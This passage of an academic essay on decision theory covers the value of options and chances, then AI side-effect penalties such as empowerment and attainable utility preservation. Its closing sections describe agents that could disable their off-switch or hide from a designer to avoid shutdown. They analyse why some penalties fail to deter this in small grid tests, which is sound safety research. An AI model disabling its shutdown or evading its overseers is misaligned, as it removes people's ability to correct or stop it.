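The sum works like the one in Good's theorem, except that Anna will learn about herself instead of about the world. If the moods are equally likely, halving each total gives a weighted average and doesn't change the ranking. The menu with both dishes is worth 2 more than the steak-only menu, and this gain is an option value of the same sort as the voucher's.

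Beth is booking too, but she has no doubts about her tastes. Steak is always worth 7 to her and fish 5, and she adds 2 for having a choice. She therefore values the steak-only menu at 7, the fish-only menu at 5 and the menu with both at 9, as Anna does. Anna follows the orthodox view and Beth has a potential term in her utility function, but an observer could not tell which is which from their choices between these menus.

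The same is true of rankings that seem unrelated to future tastes. Counting options satisfies all of Kreps's conditions. To represent it, one can invent a taste for each item that values that item at 1 and everything else at 0. The sum over tastes is then the number of items. Measures of diversity also fit if one treats each attribute as a taste that any item with the attribute satisfies. In *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, Klaus Nehring interprets a single theorem both as describing an agent who maximises expected utility under uncertainty about her later preferences and as providing a measure of effective freedom that adds up attributes.

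An orthodox economist can therefore explain many preferences for larger menus without a potential term. But he infers the agent's future tastes from how the agent ranks menus, and the agent may not expect to have those tastes. Sen's fasting man would rather have food available than be forced either to eat or to go hungry. Kreps's formula represents him as unsure whether he will want to eat. If he is certain that he will fast, the formula correctly predicts which menu he will choose but misrepresents why he chooses it.

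Uncertainty about future tastes can't explain some rankings of menus. Suppose a voter thinks that an election offers a real choice with three parties but not with one or two. She is indifferent between having party A alone, having A and B, and having A and C. On Kreps's formula, this means that neither B nor C is better than A under any of her possible tastes. Having all three parties should then be worth no more to her than having A alone, yet she prefers it. Such preferences would be evidence that she values something other than what she might later pick.

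### Evidence of final value

If people's rankings satisfy Kreps's conditions, we can test whether they value options in themselves by asking whether they would pay for an option they know they will never use. Suppose Beth is certain she will order steak but would pay extra to eat at a restaurant that also serves fish. Uncertainty about her tastes can't explain why she would pay more for a menu with fish on it.

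It is hard to establish that she knows. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard models can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it would be. In Anna's table, the fish mood contributes 2 for steak and 4 for fish. The mood could have a probability of one half and make the dishes worth 4 and 8, or a probability of one tenth and make them worth 20 and 40. Someone who pays all year to keep fish on the menu but never orders it may be guarding against a rare but powerful craving, much as homeowners buy fire insurance and never claim. Sadowski tries to recover beliefs by letting the ranking of menus vary with circumstances that an observer can see, such as the weather.

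Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, take another approach. They combine an agent's ranking of menus with her later choices from them, which may vary from one occasion to the next. They identify the conditions under which the same tastes explain both, so that she has correctly anticipated her own behaviour. Under these conditions, the probabilities and strengths of her tastes are uniquely determined. If Anna's two moods are equally likely, she should order fish about half the time, while Beth should never order it.

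Even if Beth never ordered fish, an observer could not be sure that she valued having the choice in itself. She might have wrongly expected to want fish sometimes, like someone who pays for a gym all year and never goes. The observer would need to know what she expected to order as well as what she ordered. A binding promise to order steak wouldn't settle the matter, because it would remove the choice he was trying to value.

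A cleaner comparison would use a waiter who always knows what a diner would order and brings it without asking. For Anna, this service is worth 9, as much as the full menu, because she gets the best dish in either mood. Beth would get her steak but lose the 2 she assigns to having a choice, so she would pay to order for herself. Her payment would show that she cares about more than the food, but not that she values choice for its own sake, since she may enjoy reading menus or resent having other people decide for her. Those feelings are outcomes, which the orthodox view already counts.

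### Temptation and smaller menus

Kreps assumed that removing items never improves a menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, dropped this assumption to describe people who want fewer options. In their example, a woman wants a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but she knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger off the menu.

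Gul and Pesendorfer assume instead that combining two menus produces one that is no better than the better of them and no worse than the worse. They add axioms for menus of lotteries that correspond to the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern used, including independence. The value of a menu A is then

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[\,u(x) + v(x)\,] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here u measures how good each item is when the agent can commit to it in advance, and v measures how tempting it is. She picks the item with the highest sum of the two. The formula then subtracts the temptation of the most tempting item on the menu, whether or not she picks it.

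Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. On its own, each is worth its u, because its temptation cancels out. With both on the menu, the vegetarian meal scores 10 and the hamburger 7, so she picks the vegetarian meal. But she has to resist a temptation of 3, so the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. She would give up to 3 units of utility to remove an option she isn't going to take. If the hamburger's temptation were 8, it would score 12, and she would give in. The menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

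Having a meal available makes eating nothing worth more to the man who fasts, whereas having a hamburger available makes a vegetarian meal worth less to this woman. A potential term that gives every option a positive bonus could fit his case but would have the wrong sign in hers. She also wants fewer options for a different reason than Ulysses, since her preferences stay the same all day. She can trust herself to choose the vegetarian meal but would still like to avoid the effort of resisting the hamburger.

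Choices between menus can have more than one explanation here too. Imagine another woman who makes no effort to resist and has an even chance of giving in. With both meals available, she can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so she values all three menus as the first woman does. An observer could tell them apart only at lunch, where the first woman always eats the vegetarian meal and the second eats it half the time. Gul and Pesendorfer mention such random temptation but leave it out of their model. They also leave out temptation that builds up as a menu grows, which could make a combined menu worse than either of its parts.

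Temptation can also undo the benefit of waiting. Miao's *Option Exercise with Temptation* (2004) applies Gul and Pesendorfer's model to people deciding when to use an option, such as a coupon for one film in the next few weeks. In one of its examples, an agent can act once, in any of three periods. The rewards are 2, 3 and 4, and the costs, which come one period later, are 1, 1 and 3. With no discounting, the net gains are 1, 2 and 1, so an agent who feels no temptation waits for the second period.

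Now let the strength of temptation be λ times the immediate reward. Waiting in the first period means resisting a reward of 2, which lowers the value of waiting from 2 to 2 − 2λ. Acting at once is worth 1, so the agent acts at once if λ is at least 0.5. If he could lock the coupon away until the second period, he would have nothing to resist and would get the full 2 for any λ.

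## The view that chances matter apart from what they lead to

If a hospital draws lots for its only kidney, a patient who loses gains nothing from having taken part. Some philosophers and economists think his chance still mattered.

The economist Peter Diamond used this thought in 1967 to object to expected utility theory. He was answering John Harsanyi, who had derived a form of utilitarianism by assuming that both individual and social preferences satisfy the theory's axioms. Diamond accepted this assumption for individuals, because he thought they could reasonably care only about how things turn out, but rejected it for society, which he thought also cares about how it chooses.

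### The mother's coin

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave a domestic version of the objection. A mother has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the children are Abbie and Ben, and the mother would rather give the treat to Ben if she couldn't toss a coin.

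Suppose that outcomes record only who gets the treat. If Abbie's getting it has a utility of 4 and Ben's getting it has a utility of 5, then

$$EU(\text{toss}) = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 5 = 4.5$$

The mother should therefore give the treat to Ben. If both outcomes were worth 5, the toss would be worth 5 too, and even slight trouble finding a coin would be a reason not to toss one. No other values would make the toss the best option, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers averaged.

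Independence leads to the same conclusion without any numbers. The toss gives the treat to Abbie on heads and to Ben on tails. If Ben replaces Abbie on heads, he gets the treat either way, which is the same as giving it to him outright. So if the mother likes Ben getting the treat at least as much as Abbie getting it, independence requires her to like giving it to Ben outright at least as much as tossing for it.

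She wants the coin to decide who gets the treat. If she gave the treat to Abbie and then tossed a coin for fun, Ben would be no better off.

### The case for a lost chance

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a case with higher stakes. Ann and Bob need a kidney equally badly and have an equal right to treatment, but the hospital has only one kidney. Ann gets it and Bob dies. Bradley and Stefánsson think most people would find this less bad if they learned that the hospital had held a fair lottery. Bob still dies, but he would have lived if the draw had gone the other way.

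Fairness explains why that might matter. If the hospital simply picks Ann, it gives no weight to Bob's equally strong claim. It can't satisfy both claims, but a draw lets them influence the outcome equally. Bob's chance is then part of how the hospital treated him, and losing the draw doesn't change that.

In *How Valuable are Chances?* (2015), Stefánsson and Bradley give two examples in which someone wants a chance of something without wanting the thing itself. A father announces that he will give his spare watch to one of his sons. The other son doesn't want the watch, or doesn't want it much, but is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin. A mountaineer would hate to die or be badly hurt, but thinks a climb with no such risk is hardly worth doing.

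A defender of the orthodox view can reply that these chances lead to other goods. The mountaineer gets excitement, pride and the respect of other climbers. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that she values the pride and respect only because she already thinks it worthwhile to face real risks. A simulated climb might be just as exciting, but she wouldn't value it nearly as much. In the case of the watch, having a fair chance is part of being treated equally, rather than a cause of equal treatment later.

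There is also a strong intuition that chances matter only because of what they lead to. Suppose someone finds a lottery ticket and doesn't know whether it comes from a large lottery or a small one with the same prize. She should hope it comes from the small one, since her chance of winning would be better. But *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) adds that once she knows the ticket has won, it would be irrational to prefer that it came from the small lottery. The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar point about coin tosses in 1952. Only one side can come up, so he saw no reason for what would have happened on the other side to affect the value of what does happen.

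The ticket is a good example of a chance that stops mattering, but nobody has a claim that depends on its odds. In the kidney lottery, the odds show whether the hospital treated Bob as Ann's equal, which also limits what the example can support. A one-in-a-thousand chance would hardly satisfy Bob, and entering a healthy passer-by would make the draw worse. Similarly, the mountaineer wants enough risk to need courage, but not so much that the climb is foolish. A potential term that added utility for every chance, or more utility for a larger chance, would fit none of these people.

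### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent ranks propositions, can represent the mother's preference. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the different ways in which proposition A could be true, and no two of them can be true together, the desirability of A is

$$V(A) = \sum_i V(A_i)\,P(A_i \mid A)$$

The rule alone doesn't help her, because if the toss can only turn out as "Abbie gets the treat" or "Ben gets the treat", its value is still an average of two numbers. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore add propositions about what would have happened. Each possibility in their model combines an actual world with the worlds that would have been actual under other suppositions, such as that the coin had landed the other way.

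Suppose the coin lands heads. The mother might assign these desirabilities:

| | Abbie would have got the treat on tails | Ben would have got the treat on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Abbie gets the treat | 6 | 10 |
| Ben gets the treat | 10 | 6 |

Giving a child the treat outright, so that the child gets it however the coin lands, is worth 6. If who gets the treat depends on the coin, the result is worth 10. With corresponding values for tails, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so the mother prefers it to giving either child the treat outright. The toss is no better than its possible results, but each of those results is better than the same child getting the treat outright.

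Bradley and Stefánsson use *ethical actualism* to mean the assumption that only what actually happens matters. Under that assumption, the two numbers in each row of the table must be equal, and the toss can't rank higher.

A mother can care about what would have happened and still not prefer the toss. She might count 2 for each side of the coin on which Abbie would get the treat and 3 for each side on which Ben would, whichever side lands up. Giving the treat to Abbie outright is then worth 4 to her, giving it to Ben 6, and tossing for it 5. She has given up ethical actualism, but she still prefers to give the treat to Ben. To favour a fair toss, she has to let the value of what happens on one side depend on what happens on the other. In the table, the fact that Ben rather than Abbie would have won on tails adds 4 if Abbie gets the treat on heads and subtracts 4 if Ben gets it.

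The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 which preferences fit Jeffrey's rule. His main condition is that when two propositions can't both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true must rank no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse. The mother's preferences can meet both this condition and another, which connects an agent's preferences with how probable she thinks things are.

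The mother could get the same ranking by writing "fairly" into the outcome, but Bradley and Stefánsson object that the label doesn't explain what makes the toss fair. In their model, fairness is a relation between what happens and what would have happened. The model handles regret in the same way, since getting nothing can be worse for someone who could have had a guaranteed prize. They concede that their explanation is partial. It shows where the value she places on a fair toss lies, but it still takes a moral argument to show that she is right to value it.

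### Expectations and bonuses

Under Jeffrey's averaging rule, desirability is a conditional expectation, not a sum of separate benefits, so the toss's 10 is not 6 for the treat plus a bonus of 4 for potential.

Suppose an aunt with the same values as the mother hears only that Abbie got the treat. Beforehand, she gave probability 1/2 to the mother tossing a coin, 1/4 to her giving the treat to Abbie outright and 1/4 to her giving it to Ben outright. Abbie could have got it by winning a toss or as an outright gift, each with a prior probability of 1/4, so these are now equally likely. "Abbie gets the treat" is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 to the aunt. If she learns that there was a toss, the value rises to 10, and if she learns that there wasn't, it falls to 6. The value changes because she has narrowed down the ways Abbie could have got the treat, without adding or removing a bonus.

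One can treat expectations like the aunt's as basic. On the more familiar picture, an agent starts with a utility for every complete world and uses these to work out the values of less detailed propositions. Jeffrey's theory lets her start with the propositions she can think about, as long as the values she assigns follow the averaging rule whenever she splits a proposition into cases. She may keep adding detail without ever reaching a description that settles everything, so she need not have a utility function over complete worlds.

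This also helps with agents that can't compute the utility of a whole world. Consider a machine that values pressing a button at 10 and never pressing it at −10. If the world goes on forever, a program that checks it day by day will never establish that the button stays unpressed. But the machine can still have an expected value. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. The expected value is then 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3, and the expected value falls to about −3.3. The machine can update this figure daily without evaluating any complete world.

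The argument makes expectations a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't prove that utility functions over worlds are a mistake. Expectations can be impossible to compute too. For example, if the day of the press depends on when a randomly chosen computer program stops running, no machine can calculate the exact probability that the press will ever happen.

Either way, "Ben has a chance of the treat" gets its desirability from the ways he could win or lose. Adding that figure to the desirability of what he ends up with would be double counting. The mother's table already includes her concern for fairness, as the difference between the 10s and the 6s.

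### Giving up chance neutrality

Bradley and Stefánsson's table compares what happens with what would have happened. In *How Valuable are Chances?* they work with propositions about objective chances, such as "Bob had a 0.5 chance of the kidney". They use the name *Chance Neutrality* for the assumption that once it is settled whether something happened, its chance of happening makes no difference. On this assumption, a driver who gets home and finds that a wheel was about to come off has no reason to mind the risk he ran. If A is an outcome and C states the chances of all the possible outcomes,

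$$V(A \text{ and } C) = V(A)$$

Stefánsson and Bradley prove that Chance Neutrality leads to the formula for expected utility when one combines it with the philosopher David Lewis's *Principal Principle*. According to this principle, someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better evidence about whether it will happen, should believe in it to exactly that degree. The proof has three steps:

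1. By Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of a lottery is the average of V(A and C) over its outcomes, with each weighted by the agent's degree of belief in it given C.
2. Chance Neutrality allows her to replace each V(A and C) with V(A).
3. The Principal Principle allows her to replace each degree of belief with the corresponding chance.

The result is the expected utility formula, which Stefánsson and Bradley call *Linearity*. Anyone who rejects Linearity must reject Chance Neutrality or the Principal Principle. The Principal Principle is hard to give up, since someone who ignored it might choose a 0.2 chance of $100 over a 0.3 chance of $100. In *Chance as a guide to life*, Bradley (2025) also derives a version of it from the rule that one should choose the act with the higher chance of the better result. Stefánsson and Bradley keep the principle and reject Chance Neutrality.

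They need an independent reason to reject Linearity, and they take one from a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Imagine a woman who, however rich she is, turns down an even bet to win $11 or lose $10, and suppose each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. If the utility of money explains her refusal, the 11th dollar above her present wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the 10th-to-last dollar she already has. She would also refuse if she were $21 richer, so the 32nd dollar is worth at most (10/11)² as much, and the 200th at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39 per cent. Dollars lose value so fast that even infinitely many would have a finite total worth to her, so she must turn down an even bet to lose $145 or win any sum at all.

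Nobody would call that sensible, yet many people turn down small bets. Stefánsson and Bradley think these people need not be irrational and may simply mind the chance of losing. If so, they can be cautious over $10 without being absurdly cautious over $145.

How strongly this counts against Chance Neutrality depends on whether it is reasonable for the woman to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. An orthodox economist can call her refusal a mistake, or doubt that many people would still refuse once they were rich. He can also drop the assumption that only her total wealth matters. If she dislikes losing money, then losing $10 is itself a bad outcome, and she can refuse the bet without caring about chances. Rabin's theorem is a serious problem for explaining caution by the declining value of extra money, but the fairness cases give a more direct reason to think that chances themselves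 can matter.

Stefánsson and Bradley also have to address cases where chances matter only as evidence of other facts. Many people feel that learning they have a fatal disease would be worse if they also learned that it strikes one person in a billion. A patient might reasonably dislike this news because few researchers work on such a rare disease. To exclude such cases, Stefánsson and Bradley restate Chance Neutrality so that it applies to complete descriptions of everything except the chances. A patient who knows all the other facts, including the state of research, and still minds the odds violates the restated assumption too.

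### Risk as something to want or avoid

In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) apply the theory to attitudes to risk in general. They argue that these attitudes are desires about how chances are distributed.

The philosopher Bengt Hansson tells a story about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves. He turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. An analyst trained in expected utility theory concludes that he dislikes risk. The gambler says this is nonsense, because he got used to risk long ago and just has no use for a second or third copy. Another person might turn down the same offer because she hates gambling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory represents both refusals by the same shape of utility function.

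If chances can have value of their own, the two people differ. Suppose a woman values $100 for certain at 10, $50 for certain at 5 and getting nothing for certain at 0. Each dollar is worth the same to her. But she values getting nothing after a gamble she might have won at −2. She then values an even gamble between $100 and nothing at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, so she prefers the certain $50. An analyst who assumed Chance Neutrality would wrongly infer that the second $50 means less to her than the first.

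The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* also distinguishes the two people, by giving each agent a risk function in addition to her utilities and probabilities. Stefánsson and Bradley object that this treats attitudes to risk as something other than desires. If outcomes record only who gets the kidney, Buchak's theory also can't represent Diamond's case, because a lottery's value in the theory never exceeds that of its best prize.

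### Hope and dread

Waiting for a result can be pleasant or horrible, but these feelings are separate from the value of the chance. In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus described agents who care when they learn something, even if they can't act on the news. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent gets something worth 1 or 0 next year, and she values her prospects by squaring their expected worth. If she learns the result today, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.5. If she waits a year, it is worth 0.5² = 0.25, so she would rather know now. An agent who took square roots instead would get 0.5 for learning today and about 0.71 for waiting, so she would rather wait.

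Kreps and Porteus's formula represents these preferences but doesn't explain them. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy offered an explanation in 2001 by extending expected utility theory to feelings such as hope and anxiety that people have before they learn what will happen.

A defender of the orthodox view can count such feelings without giving any value to chances. Suppose a man has an even chance of being healthy, worth 100, or ill, worth 0. If he has to wait a week for the test result, he will suffer 7 units of dread. The dread is an event in his life, just as a toothache would be, and it is part of both possible histories. A week of dread followed by good news is worth 93, and a week of dread followed by bad news is worth −7. Waiting is therefore worth 43, while hearing the result at once is worth 50.

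Disappointment afterwards is also an event, and it might explain a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the puzzle consists of two choices:

| | Option many people prefer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | £1,000 for certain | 80% chance of £1,000, 19% chance of £1,200, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 19% chance of £1,200, otherwise nothing | 20% chance of £1,000, otherwise nothing |

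No utilities for money fit both preferences. Subtracting the 80% chance of £1,000 from both sides of Choice 1 leaves a 20% chance of £1,000 against a 19% chance of £1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing. Preferring the certain £1,000 in Choice 1 means that the 20% chance of £1,000 is worth more than that alternative, whereas the preference in Choice 2 means that it is worth less. But someone who missed out on a certain £1,000 would feel worse than someone who probably wouldn't have won anyway. If "nothing, with great frustration" is a different outcome from "nothing, with a little frustration", both preferences can maximise expected utility.

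The textbook then removes the feelings from the case. The person choosing is now near death, the draw will take place after she dies, and the money will go to her children, who will never learn how she chose. Nobody will feel frustrated, but she may still have both preferences if she likes predictable results, in which case she cares about the risk itself.

In the kidney case too, Bob can have hope without a chance, if the hospital tells him that it will hold a lottery but has already promised the kidney to Ann. A fair lottery held while he is unconscious would give him a chance but no hope. Someone might think that the hospital that held the fair lottery treated him better, even though he dies in both cases and only the lie gave him any comfort. That person may value the chance itself or may only object to the lie. To rule out the lie, one can compare two hospitals that tell him nothing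 while he is unconscious, one that holds a lottery and one that simply picks Ann.

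## Proposals to aim at potential when the right goal is unknown

The mother who tosses a coin for a treat knows what she wants, but another argument for potential concerns agents who don't. If nobody can yet say which outcomes are best, an agent should keep many of them reachable, so that the best one is still available when someone identifies it. The argument applies both to humanity as a whole and to machines whose designers can't write down the right goal.

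Like Good's theorem, the argument works only for someone who will learn something before she chooses and will then choose sensibly, and it gives options only instrumental value. Unlike in the voucher case, nobody can calculate the expected utility, so some measure of potential must stand in for it, as the number of available moves does in a chess program.

### Humanity's potential

Philosophers who study threats to humanity's future have defined those threats in terms of its potential. In 2013 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2020 Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

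These definitions cover more than extinction because a catastrophe can do great damage without killing everyone. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime's takeover did most of the damage.

They then change the example so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. If the takeover doesn't count as a catastrophe, the definition leaves out the kind of event people should try to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential "isn't binary" and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover is one catastrophe, and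 losing the last chance of escape would be another. An escape would be a large gain in expected value, which they call an *existential eucatastrophe*.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks what "potential" would have to mean for the older definitions to work. One candidate is the value of the best future that is still possible. Suppose that future is worth 1,000, and a dictatorship reduces its probability from 0.5 to 0.001. The best possible future is still worth 1,000, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, even though that future's contribution to expected value has fallen from 500 to 1. In Greaves's own example, the dictatorship has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, and she thinks it should clearly count as a catastrophe.

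If "the best possible future" is taken literally, it might never get worse, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. One could count only realistic possibilities, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, which leads back to expected value.

Potential could also be the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this reading because many of the scenarios that worry people, including permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes precisely because humanity won't act well. She admits that her argument isn't watertight, but concludes that on the best understanding of potential, a definition that uses it is equivalent to one that uses expected value.

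Using expected value to identify a catastrophe can also give it the wrong date. If a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent and its subjects find out years later, their estimate of the future's value drops on the day they find out, but the catastrophe happened earlier. Greaves avoids this by asking what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence for, so the discovery doesn't count as the catastrophe because it didn't cause the lock-in.

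If she is right, adding a separate term for humanity's potential to the expected value of the future would be double counting. A person who is unsure what matters can still assign a value to each future by averaging over the possibilities. Expected value requires such values, and the argument from ignorance was based on the premise that nobody had them. "Potential" may still be a useful word for people who disagree about what a good future would contain but agree that a dictatorship would rule it out.

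### Empowerment

A machine needs a quantity that it can calculate. In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions can determine its future state. They borrowed the idea of *channel capacity* from the theory of communication, where it means the most information that a sender can get through a line. For empowerment, the agent's actions are the message and the state that follows is what arrives at the other end. As Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, state the definition, an agent in state s at time t has an empowerment over n steps of

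$$\max_{p(a^n \mid s_t)} I(a^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

Here aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits someone would learn about the later state by being told the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could pick its sequence at random.

If actions have certain results, the formula reduces to counting. Empowerment is then the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different states that the agent can reach. Take a robot on a grid that can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. In two steps it has 5 × 5 = 25 sequences of actions, but many of them lead to the same place, since moving left and then right is no different from staying put. In the open it can reach 13 cells:

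$$\log_2 13 \approx 3.70 \text{ bits}$$

In a corner, where moves into a wall have no effect, the robot can reach only 6 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. Beside a single wall it can reach 9, which gives 3.17 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore leave the corner and keep away from the walls, even though it gets no reward for being in any particular place. It will also avoid a pit it can't climb out of, where its empowerment would be zero.

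When results are uncertain, empowerment depends on control as well as variety. An agent with two buttons, each of which reliably lights its own lamp, has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, the agent has about 0.53 bits. If the buttons make no difference to which lamp comes on, it has zero, even though both lamps are still possible. So empowerment doesn't reward an agent for making the future unpredictable.

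The result also depends on how far ahead the designer tells the machine to look. In a five-by-five room, a robot can get from any cell to any other within eight steps. Over eight steps its empowerment is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits everywhere, so maximizing empowerment no longer favors leaving the corner.

Researchers have used empowerment to get machines to explore when they have no other goal. Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that designers might instead reduce accidental damage by *minimising* a machine's empowerment, since an agent with more control tends to have larger side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli object in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) that the measure is too sensitive to how a designer encodes actions. For example, a robot that makes two moves per command has 3.70 bits of empowerment after one command in the open, while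 a robot that makes one move per command has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, though both can eventually reach the same places.

Empowerment, like counting the items on a menu, ignores how good the options are. This matters less when a designer has no idea which cells are good. But designers usually know more than that, and a designer who knows that half of the cells are worthless cannot convey this to the machine through empowerment.

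### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues start with a designer who gives a machine the wrong goal and later corrects it. The correction is useless if the machine has already done something it can't undo. A factory robot with the wrong reward might go to the wrong place, which is easy to fix, or break expensive equipment, which is hard to fix. They argue that such damage makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the correct one. A robot that stays able to achieve a range of other goals may therefore stay able to achieve the correct goal, even if nobody has told it what that is.

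Their method is called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies the main reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. For each auxiliary reward, the agent learns a function Qᵢ(s,a), the expected total of that reward if it takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for that reward. It compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

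The agent then maximises the main reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The number λ determines how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the sum makes the penalty a proportion, so it doesn't matter what units the auxiliary rewards are in.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 4, 3 and 3 to it if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the robot can never get it out, would change these values to 1, 3 and 1. The penalty is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, which is half the original total of 10. If λ is 0.67, the push lowers the robot's score by about 0.34. If a detour around the crate lowers the score by only 0.1 in all, and the reward for arriving is 1 either way, the robot will take the detour without any instruction about crates or corners.

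Unlike empowerment, this penalty gives the robot no reason to gain more options. It uses the absolute size of each change, so a large gain in capability is penalized as much as an equally large loss. Gains are penalized, even though a robot that is better at everything would also be better at the correct goal, because the designer must still be able to make the correction. If a robot expects its designer to switch it off, avoiding this makes it more able to achieve nearly every goal than doing nothing would. A penalty for losses alone would therefore not deter it from hiding from her.

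Not knowing the right goal is a reason to keep options that might turn out to matter, but moving from attainable utility preservation to maximising empowerment requires a further argument for acquiring as many options as possible.

### Relative reachability

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a similar penalty, called *relative reachability*, which depends on the states an agent can get to. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the reachability of state s from the agent's present state s̃ is

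$$R_\gamma(\tilde{s};s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(\tilde{s};s)}\big]$$

where π is a way of acting, N is the number of steps it takes to get to s, and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a state that is three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and one that the agent can never reach has zero. As γ approaches 1, reachability becomes the probability of ever getting there. The agent incurs a penalty when states become harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

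Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility preservation in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state and only losses count. It takes a lot of computation because it needs a value for every pair of states, which means 100 million values for 10,000 states. With attainable utility preservation in general, the designer can choose how many auxiliary rewards to use.

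If the penalty compares the world with how it started, the agent is penalised even for the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the world with how it would now be had the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo its own work. For example, an agent might earn a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the rescue, so the penalty grows at every later moment the vase is intact. The agent can stop this by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues therefore compare acting with doing nothing from the current state at each step, so leaving the rescued vase alone adds no penalty.

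### Tests on small grids

Turner and colleagues tested these methods on five small grids, in which an agent could move in four directions or do nothing. On four of the grids it earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell within 20 steps, and on the fifth for rescuing a vase. Each grid also had a possible side effect, for which the researchers took 2 points off the agent's score without letting it see the deduction:

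- *Crate*: the agent can push a crate into a corner for good.
- *Person*: it can bump into someone who is pacing across its path.
- *Off-switch*: it can disable the switch that would otherwise shut it down after two steps.
- *Vase*: it can put the vase back on the belt after rescuing it.
- *Pallet*: it can interfere with a moving pallet that is none of its business.

Each auxiliary reward assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The default settings were 30 auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. The table lists the agents that achieved the best outcome on each grid.

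| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility preservation, planning ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
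| The same, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| The same, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The version without planning failed the off-switch test because it compared actions only one step ahead. Suppose the single auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that the agent stays on. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so doing nothing is worth 249. The penalty is the difference between these values, only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent runs forever or is shut off. The planning agents avoided this by comparing the results only after following each action with several steps of doing nothing.

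Relative reachability did worse because it counted only losses and compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used their design choices on both points. The table is therefore better evidence about how to design a penalty than about whether to measure reachable states or achievable goals.

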